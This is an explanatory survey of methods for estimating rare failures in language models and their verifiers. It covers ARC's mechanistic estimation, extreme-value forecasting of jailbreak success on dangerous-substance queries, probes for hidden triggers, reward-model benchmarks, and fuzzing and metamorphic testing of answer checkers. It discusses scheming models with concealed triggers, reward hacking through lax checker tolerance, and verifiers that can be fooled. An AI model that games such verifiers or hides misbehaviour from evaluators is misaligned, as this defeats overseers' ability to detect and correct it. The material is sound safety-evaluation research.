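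Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of importance sampling, both based on the target's logit, the score that determines whether the model outputs that token. Token-gradient sampling calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the logit on average. It makes the tokens that raise it more likely, draws new inputs and repeats. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. They adapted its steps from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

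Another method extrapolates from the model's internal activations, so it does not require finding any input that produces the target. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would reach zero.

A more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final activations into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the target appears only when each part has a value that occurs once in 1,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the two values occur together once in a million inputs, so a sample of 65,536 inputs will probably contain no such case. But about 66 of those inputs will have the right value for the first part, and about 66 will have it for the second. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial samples, and about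 4,300 of them, or one in a million, produce the target.

Squared error would be a poor way to score these estimates because a guess of zero is extremely accurate in absolute terms when an event is very rare (*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, 2026). Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

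An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first passed each method's outputs through a fitted curve that replaced zeros with a small positive number. Fitting the curve required the true probabilities of other targets, which an evaluator looking for an unknown failure would not have. They used the best constant guess to represent random sampling. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions.

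| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings sampling was typically off by a factor of about five, compared with 14 for the constant guess. Its loss varied widely between types of prompt. It was 0.55 on one type and 2.30 on strings of capitalised code tokens, where the constant guess scored 2.49. Extra samples improved quadratic logit decomposition only up to a point, and it stayed worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the assumption that the two parts are independent.

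The Alignment Research Center, where both worked, still preferred extrapolation. Its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Importance sampling would estimate the probability of a chosen hash as zero, because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. Treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶.

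### Calculating a failure rate from the weights

After these experiments, Hilton and colleagues turned to theoretical work on simpler networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator that predicts a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same computing time. The estimator may use an explanation of the network about as long as the network's list of weights, and no human needs to understand the explanation.

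The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which the center doesn't define formally. Roughly, it means that the estimator deduces the average from the network's structure. Suppose a network returns 1 on 100 randomly chosen n-bit inputs. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with a default guess of 0 and no explanation for the pattern would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it assumes the output is 0 on every input it hasn't checked.

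To show how knowing a failure's structure could help, the center imagines a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the failure by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. An evaluator who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which the center says takes roughly three million samples. That estimate is optimistic, because with a million samples per condition there is about a 75% chance that at least one condition never appears, making the product zero. Ten million samples per condition would nearly always avoid this, and the total of 30 million would still be far less than 10¹⁸.

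The center published its first full results in 2026. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function. The networks had random weights and Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs.

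The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running any input through the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm has an exact rule for matrix multiplication and approximates the nonlinear functions with polynomials. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows.

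Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinear functions, the best version of their method is faster than random sampling by a factor of n when high accuracy is needed. In experiments at width 256, its error was about 1,000 times smaller than random sampling's for the same computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

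They also tested rare events by estimating the probability that a value in the last layer exceeds 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, about one in 570,000.

These guarantees hold for networks with random weights, but a trained judge's weights are far from random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with input distributions known only through examples. Announcing the result in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the researchers compare it to the base case of a proof by induction and expect the inductive step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. In 2025 they had made partial progress on two-layer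 networks in which only the second layer was trained. The long-term plan, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small.

### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries usually rises as the set grows, and the paper forecasts how fast it rises with a method that doesn't require reading the network's weights.

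The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for the score −ln(−ln P), where P is a query's elicitation probability. Under this assumption, the score that one query in n exceeds rises linearly with ln n once n is large. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger n.

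For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it is multiplied by two-thirds. If the scores follow a straight line, it is multiplied by two-thirds again with each further tenfold increase in queries, giving 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%.

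Jones and colleagues tested this on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 500,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

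| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Of all these forecasts, 34% were too low, compared with 72% of those made with the bell curve. Forecasts were much closer in a test with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, where the average error was five percentage points.

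The method assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a group that nearly always triggers a harmful answer, while every other query is almost harmless. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the group, in which case the highest scores in the test would not reveal that it exists. Among 90,000 queries, about nine would come from the group. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

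The researchers tested their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them required generating the larger set of queries. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which would mean extrapolating six orders of magnitude from a test of 1,000. They drew the test queries and the later ones from the same distribution, and note that real attackers may adapt.

### A sample bound for probes

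Srivastava considers an evaluator with a probe, a program that examines a model's internals and predicts whether an input activates a hidden trigger. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggering inputs it detects plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. By Srivastava's theorem, estimating the risk in use to within t, with an error probability of at most η, takes (18/γ²t²) ln(12/η) inputs from actual use and as many from the test distribution.

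Suppose the probe detects 90% of triggers and clears 95% of other inputs, so γ is 0.85. For an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.37 million inputs of each kind, however rare the trigger is in testing. The method requires inputs from actual use, which an evaluator usually lacks before release, so it usually can't overcome the limits on black-box evaluation at that stage. An evaluator who had those inputs and could measure the loss on each would need only about 18,400 to estimate the risk directly to the same accuracy.

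A probe would be more useful if the evaluator had inputs from actual use but no correct verdicts for them. The evaluator could then use the probe to count triggers, but would still need to know the loss each one causes. Srivastava's formula for estimating that loss does not hold in general. If 1% of inputs are triggers that each cause a loss of 1, other inputs cause none, and the probe classifies 90% of each kind correctly, the formula gives a loss per trigger of about 0.09 instead of 1. Measuring the probe's quality also requires examples of triggers, so the evaluator must already have found the failure.

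### Whether good estimates are possible

A former researcher at the Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone can estimate such probabilities well for large models. The researcher's example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes a response of at least 100 words that ends in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and the researcher sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

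The center doesn't expect exact answers, because accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard. It hopes for estimates good enough to detect a model that deliberately misbehaves. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the idea with logical formulas. A clause that joins three different variables with "or" is true for seven-eighths of all assignments of true and false values. Multiplying gives (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, as the chance that a random assignment satisfies 100 such clauses. This estimate is exactly right on average for random formulas, but it could be very wrong for a formula that someone chose for its high satisfaction rate. The center therefore proposes following the selection process and updating the estimate as training shapes the network.

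It therefore aims for estimates that reflect as much knowledge as the model or its training process has. After a year at the center, the critic could not explain what it means for an estimate to reflect as much knowledge as the training process has. The other reading is to extract the probability that a scheming model assigns to getting its chance to act. To the critic, this seems no easier than extracting any other belief the model hides.

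The critic also pointed out that the center's method had lost to importance sampling in the 2024 experiments. In the later results on random networks, the center's algorithm beat every baseline it was compared with, over a wide range of rare events. This partly addresses the criticism, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would work on trained networks.

Training could create structure that layer-by-layer methods miss. The center describes a network that computes a random-looking bit from its input, computes it again in the next layer and checks that the two match, which they always do. A method that models each layer separately may treat the bits as independent coin flips and estimate that they match half the time. A judge that checks an answer by repeating a calculation might cause the same problem.

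### Which inputs to average over

A failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs, and nobody has settled which distribution these methods should use. The critic imagines a model that fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, where each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three occur together about eight times in a trillion if the properties are independent, but if they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high. The true rate depends on how often the properties coincide in the prompts people write, and it may not be possible to work that out from the network's weights.

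The center replies that it needs to know about such correlations only if the model has learned them, in which case the weights should contain them. The critic finds this reasonable for detecting a scheming model but doubts that it would help predict accidental failures, because the model has no reason to have learned how often they occur. For a verifier, an estimate that assumes independence could also become less accurate during training if the policy learns to produce the combination that fools the judge.

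The matching sampling principle assumes uniformly random inputs. It can also cover realistic inputs if we treat a program that generates them from random bits as part of the network. Someone still has to write that program so that its outputs resemble the inputs the network receives in use.

To avoid predicting real inputs, the center suggests treating a red team, a group that searches for failures, as a random process and estimating the probability that it would eventually find a failure, even if it has found none so far. Developers could then search for distributions where this probability is relatively high and train the model to reduce it. The critic thinks this could improve adversarial training even with simple estimators, but worries that a model might learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

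A model could also misbehave only on a trigger that hardly any constructed distribution would contain. Paul Christiano, who founded the center, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Even a perfect estimator would give this failure an extremely small probability, and training against such a weak signal would probably change nothing. The center hopes eventually to understand future inputs as well as the model does. The critic knows of no proposed solution.

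### Applying the methods to a judge or reward model

To estimate how often a verifier fails, an evaluator would first need a program that recognises wrong verdicts. The center's plan relies on a "catastrophe detector", probably a weaker trusted model given extra time to examine a stronger model's actions. That detector is itself a verifier, and if it can never recognise some harmful action, even a perfect estimate of how often it flags actions would not count that one.

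For some verifiers, the evaluator could avoid this problem by testing only on outputs deliberately made wrong, such as mathematics solutions with an altered final answer. Every acceptance is then a false positive. If the judge gives its verdict as a single token, this closely matches the task Wu and Hilton studied, with "correct" as the target token. But altered solutions may not resemble a policy's own mistakes, so the estimate would apply only to altered solutions.

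The evaluator would also need realistic inputs. Wu and Hilton tested only inputs with independent tokens, which mostly produce gibberish, and they suggest drawing inputs from a separate generative model instead. A policy could serve as that model. According to the center's summary of the experiments, the two extrapolation methods could be applied to such inputs unchanged. Importance sampling would need more work, because token-gradient sampling is defined only for independent tokens and the random walk would need a new way to propose changes that keep the text coherent.

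The forecasting method might transfer more easily. An evaluator could run a judge repeatedly on each wrong answer, measure how often it accepts, and extrapolate from the highest rates. A reward model usually gives a fixed score, so the evaluator would extrapolate from the highest scores given to wrong answers and would have to check that those scores follow a predictable tail. The method requires no access to weights. A judge that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand for many different reasons might have such a tail, but a judge with a single abrupt flaw, such as approving an answer that is only a colon, probably would not.

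Any of these methods would need checking against true failure rates. Repeating Wu and Hilton's check would take 4.3 billion verdicts for each input distribution, so the first tests would have to use small judges with short inputs. A method that proved accurate in those tests might still be inaccurate for larger judges.

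## Fixed test sets for reward models and judges

Developers usually choose a reward model or judge by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs labeled with the correct verdicts. A benchmark can rank verifiers by their common mistakes but provides little information about rare ones, because even a perfect score on 2,000 items is compatible with a failure rate of 0.15%.

### How RewardBench 2 tests a reward model

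*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts for testing reward models. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses and earns a point if it gives the only right one the highest score. Guessing would earn 25%, compared with 50% on older benchmarks that offer two responses. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in other benchmarks. Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from tests of finished language models, which made it hard to tell whether a reward model would help with anything else.

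The final score is the average over six domains. The table shows how Malik and colleagues obtained the right verdict in each domain and how the top reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored. Its average was 84.1%.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the verdict | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which response is accurate | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% |
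| Mathematics | 183 | Majority answer of several models, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applies a rubric, then a check by hand | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered question | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | People write the answers with help from AI | 81.2% |

The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise, training could push a policy towards "red" and away from "green", even though both are right.

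Some of these scores are imprecise. The 66.3% for precise instructions is based on 160 prompts, so it has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The scores also depend on how the wrong responses were produced. In the factuality domain, reward models spotted errors that a language model had inserted on request more easily than errors that models made unprompted. A benchmark built only from inserted errors would therefore make reward models look better than they are.

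Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues trained. The researchers suspect that some developers tuned their models to the older benchmark, which is a risk with any public test set.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in use. For best-of-16 sampling, they had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the average quality of the responses they selected was 0.87. They used a fairly weak model to write the responses because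 stronger models got so many right that the choice of reward model mattered less, and the results became too noisy to be useful. The correlation may not hold for a strong language model whose few errors are hard to spot.

They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table's last two columns use different sets of tests, so values should only be compared within a column.

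| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar training prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately poor (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at picking responses, but they barely improved the policy in training. Without the deliberately poor models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.7. That figure depends heavily on which reward models Malik and colleagues included, but it shows that a ranking can be badly misleading. Very low scores did predict poor results. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark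 score made almost no difference to the trained policy.

Lineage here means the branch of training that a model comes from. The policy and the three reward models in the third row all descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the policy went through the Tulu training recipe, while the reward models started from Meta's Instruct version. Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters so much. They found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, and they cite work by Razin and colleagues showing that both the spread of a reward model's scores and its accuracy affect training. The best-of-16 responses came from the same starting policy, so the three reward models could evidently rank its outputs well at first, which suggests that the problem arose during training. The same pattern appeared with three other benchmarks, so testing on more benchmarks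 would not have revealed the problem.

The practical advice is therefore to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own base model. Downloading the high-scoring model itself may work for best-of-n selection but not for training.

Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) also found, in *Nemotron-Cascade*, that reward models with low scores on the original RewardBench usually produced poorly aligned policies, but that the one with the highest score did not necessarily produce the best. They suspect that scores above 90% no longer distinguish between reward models, and note that training adds random variation. Still, when they compared reward models of four sizes, the largest had the highest score and trained the best policy.

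Their smallest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 92.0%, and the largest, with 72 billion, scored 95.2%. Although the scores were only about three points apart, policies could exploit the small model more easily. Policies trained with it raised their rewards by writing longer responses, whereas response lengths stayed much more stable with the large one. But after training with the large model, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on a test of strict instruction-following fell by about 21 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to overlap between the training and test prompts, but also to the reward model's preference for qualities that conflict with strict constraints. RewardBench had no domain for precise instructions, but RewardBench 2 later added one.

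### Metamorphic testing

Every benchmark needs labels, which can be wrong. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output. Researchers usually apply it to language models, for example by rephrasing a question and checking that the answer stays the same. Xin (2026) applied it to answer checkers in *Where the Verifier Fails*. If a checker rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, nobody needs to judge whether this is an error. Changing the answer to a mathematically different one tests for false positives in the same way.

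Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and applied 43 kinds of rewriting. Four checker configurations gave 307,420 verdicts in total. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle. For example, a program not expected to extract an answer from a sentence lost no marks for failing to do so. The table shows the results for rewrites that preserve the answer's meaning.

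| Checker | Rewrites | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string rules | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The last two rows show two settings of the same software library, which disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A model's reported accuracy can therefore depend on a setting that papers rarely mention. The cascade never rejected a correct answer, but it crashed on or failed to parse one in eight. A training run that gave such answers no reward would penalise the policy for the checker's errors.

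Xin's main conclusion is that stray spaces and punctuation cause checkers more trouble than difficult mathematics. In the LaTeX setting, rewrites that changed spaces or punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop to a correct answer could be enough to get it rejected. But that share depends partly on the mix of rewrites in the test, about half of which were of this kind. The same checker rejected answers in set notation just as often (37.5%, against 37.2% for spaces and punctuation), but these caused only 3.8% of its failures because the test had 634 of them. If a policy often answered in set notation, those answers would make up a larger share of the checker's failures.

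For the same reason, these percentages are not error rates on real outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct responses to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Xin's method shows which forms of an answer a checker mishandles. Estimating an error rate also requires measuring how often a policy writes those forms.

### A fault that appears only with large answers

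Xin also tested the checkers on wrong answers that were one more or one less than the reference answer. Three checkers rejected all of them, but the three-stage cascade accepted 16.0%, and sorting the results by the size of the reference answer shows why.

| Reference answer | Off-by-one answers tested | Accepted by the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 1,081 | 0% |
| 10,000 or more | 206 | 100% |

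The cascade first compares the two answers as text. If they differ, it compares them as numbers and accepts a relative difference of up to 0.01% to allow for rounding. For a reference of 500, the tolerance is 0.05, so the wrong answer 501 fails. For a reference of 10,000, the tolerance is 1, so 10,001 passes. The failure region widens as the reference grows. The cascade accepts 200 wrong whole numbers when the reference is one million, and about 200,000 when it is one billion.

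A sample of ordinary outputs could easily miss this. Suppose that 2% of problems have an answer of at least 10,000, that the policy gets half of these wrong, and that one in 50 of those wrong answers falls within the tolerance. The failure then occurs in one in 5,000 outputs on average, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs has an 82% chance of missing it. Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular source of test problems, could never reveal it, because their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and no wrong whole number can pass in that range.

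Even metamorphic testing could have missed this fault. If Xin had used only the 1,081 references below 10,000, the cascade would have made no errors, and the zero-failure bound would have put its error rate on off-by-one answers below 0.3%. That bound would have been correct for small references, but the error rate for large ones is 100%. The same rewriting rule revealed the fault only because the references covered a wide enough range.

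A policy could reach this region without trying to cheat. There are 50,847,534 prime numbers below one billion. The logarithmic integral, a standard approximation, gives 50,849,235. That is too high by 1,701, but the error is only 0.003%, so the cascade would accept it. A policy that learned to approximate large counts would receive the same reward as one that computed them exactly. Xin did no training, so it is unclear how often this would happen. The cascade was a reference implementation that Xin included for comparison, and nobody has measured how many checkers in use share its tolerance.

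This failure is rare in an ordinary sample, but anyone who thinks to look for it can find it with a single test that uses a large reference value. Someone reading the code would also find it if they considered what 0.01% means for a large number.

### Auditing a verifier's decisions

When no rewriting rule applies, someone can check a sample of a verifier's decisions by hand. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check of 177 decisions. The paper's dataset contains 4,707 false mathematical claims, most of them made by removing one assumption from a true theorem. For example, every group of prime order is commutative, but the claim is false without the word "prime", because the group of permutations of three objects is not commutative. A policy has to propose a counterexample, and a short Python program checks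 that it satisfies the remaining assumptions and violates the conclusion. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each claim.

One of the researchers judged 101 proposals that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. Two acceptances and two rejections were wrong, so the programs were right 97.7% of the time (95% confidence interval about 94.3% to 99.4%). The acceptances matter most for training, and 2.0% of the accepted counterexamples in this sample were invalid (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). One training run produced about 56,000 proposals, so there could still have been hundreds of rewarded errors.

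Zouak and colleagues also report that they found no evidence of reward hacking and traced no error to a faulty program. If none of the 101 acceptances involved reward hacking, the zero-failure bound allows a rate of up to 2.9%. That bound applies only to outputs like those in the audit, which all came from the held-out test set. The audit included none of the programs that supplied the reward in training, which belonged to other claims. If a policy had learned a trick specific to one of those programs, it would not have shown it on the test set. Of the 177 proposals, 31 came from a model that had not yet trained against any of the programs.

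The statement that no program was at fault is also hard to reconcile with one of the two wrong acceptances. In that case, the program accepted a proposal that satisfied the assumptions but did not violate the conclusion, which the program was supposed to check. Zouak and colleagues explain that the programs use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the cases that arise. A shortcut may have failed in this case.

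One of the wrong rejections had a different cause. The claim was still true after the assumption was removed, so no counterexample existed. The policy correctly declined to give one but received no credit. Any proposal that the program accepts for such a claim is a false positive. Zouak and colleagues found one such claim in their audit and can't say how many others are among the 4,707.

They acknowledge most of these limits, saying that 177 decisions give only a rough bound on the error rate and that a larger audit with several independent reviewers would support stronger claims. The audit is good evidence that most of the programs' decisions are right, which is what they needed to compare training methods.

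### Judges of research proposals

Labels are even scarcer when the task requires expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons where a researcher was very confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

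They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label on 77% of these pairs, based on the 85 they could check. The best of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and the worst agreed on about 41%. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 68% to 86% for the researchers and 50% to 70% for Fable 5. These intervals are probably too narrow, since one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

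The gap between the researchers and Fable 5 is therefore probably real, but the model's lead over chance is uncertain. If 19 judges guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which would be a strange coincidence if it were guessing. The other 18 models all scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

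The average also hides a systematic error. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts, according to Baig and colleagues. That implies it chose the preferred proposal in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both answered the same prompt. In those cases, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. Many models also changed their choice when the proposals swapped places, and their stated probabilities shifted by up to 25 percentage points.

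A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might have changed both the labels and the model's answers. On the other hand, keeping only clear-cut pairs made the test easier. A judge in use would also face the close comparisons that Baig and colleagues removed, and there may be no expert consensus to match on many of those.

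Other studies of research proposals were more favourable to AI judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals correlated at 0.56, and the three best judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The researchers concluded that judges are a reasonable substitute for experts.

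The second comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because averaging two people's scores removes some of the noise and makes the average easier to match than one person's scores. If two experts have a correlation of 0.56, a third, equally good expert would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. All three judges had lower correlations than that, but 50 proposals are too few to be sure of the difference. The confidence interval for a correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.33 to 0.73.

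These results conflict less with TASTE than they seem to. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.59 means the judge and an expert would agree on about 70% of random pairs. That is near the top of the range in *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers. Its 14 judges agreed with the researchers on 59.5% to 72.6% of comparisons, with most in the low to mid 60s. The proposals in the first two studies came from several systems, so some differences in quality may have been easier to see than in TASTE, where a single system wrote everything.

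### Panels of judges

One way to reduce judging errors is to take a majority vote of several judges. If nine judges each made independent errors 30% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. Real judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, so voting reduces errors by less than this.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with nine language models as judges on about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of effective votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is that correlation. For nine judges, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Kaur applies the same correction to test items written from one template.

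Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges would give fewer than 2.6 effective votes. Choosing judges that make different mistakes is more efficient. The study's least correlated pair had a correlation of 0.161, which gives 1.72 effective votes.

The number of effective votes describes how much a panel reduces random error, but it can understate the problem of shared mistakes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these labels may be wrong, which would make the judges look more alike than they are. But about half of the shared errors followed the same pattern, with judges reporting a contradiction on items labeled as having none.

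A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. All nine judges were right on 290 items. If they all gave the same wrong answer on each of the 51 items, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. Shared errors also affect benchmarks that use agreement between models as ground truth. For the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% of items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about which response was accurate. If both models made the same mistake on an item, it would have stayed in, and a reward model that got it right would have lost a point.

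## Searching for inputs that fool a verifier

Evaluators can also search for failures deliberately, using each verdict to decide what to try next. A single confirmed failure proves that the verifier can be fooled, whatever distribution the input came from. It does not show how often the verifier fails in use, because an ordinary policy might write such an output once in a thousand attempts or never.

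A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The zero-failure bound does not apply, because a search does not draw inputs independently from the test distribution. To put a limit on failures from a failed search, the evaluator needs to know the search's power, meaning how likely it was to find a failure if one existed. That power is practically zero for a cryptographically hidden failure, and somebody has to measure it for other kinds.

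### Fuzzing verifiers before training

Software testers look for faults by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd or malformed inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests that an agent sends to other software) and short programs. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict version of each verifier. The faulty one contained common programming mistakes, such as checking that a tool call has the required fields but ignoring their values, and the strict one corrected them. A generator produced right and wrong outputs by category, with the correct verdict fixed in advance, and both versions graded them. The table shows averages over ten runs.

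| Verifier | Wrong outputs per run | Faulty version accepts | Strict version accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray also measured how quickly a black-box search finds a failure when it picks outputs from a fixed pool of templates. Within two queries, the search fooled the faulty arithmetic verifier in 94 of 100 trials and the faulty tool-call verifier in 98. Within four queries, it succeeded in every trial. The search was fast because many outputs in the pool fooled the verifiers. If three-quarters of the pool fooled the arithmetic verifier, blind guessing would do about as well against it, since 1 − 0.25² is about 0.94 and 1 − 0.25⁴ is about 0.996.

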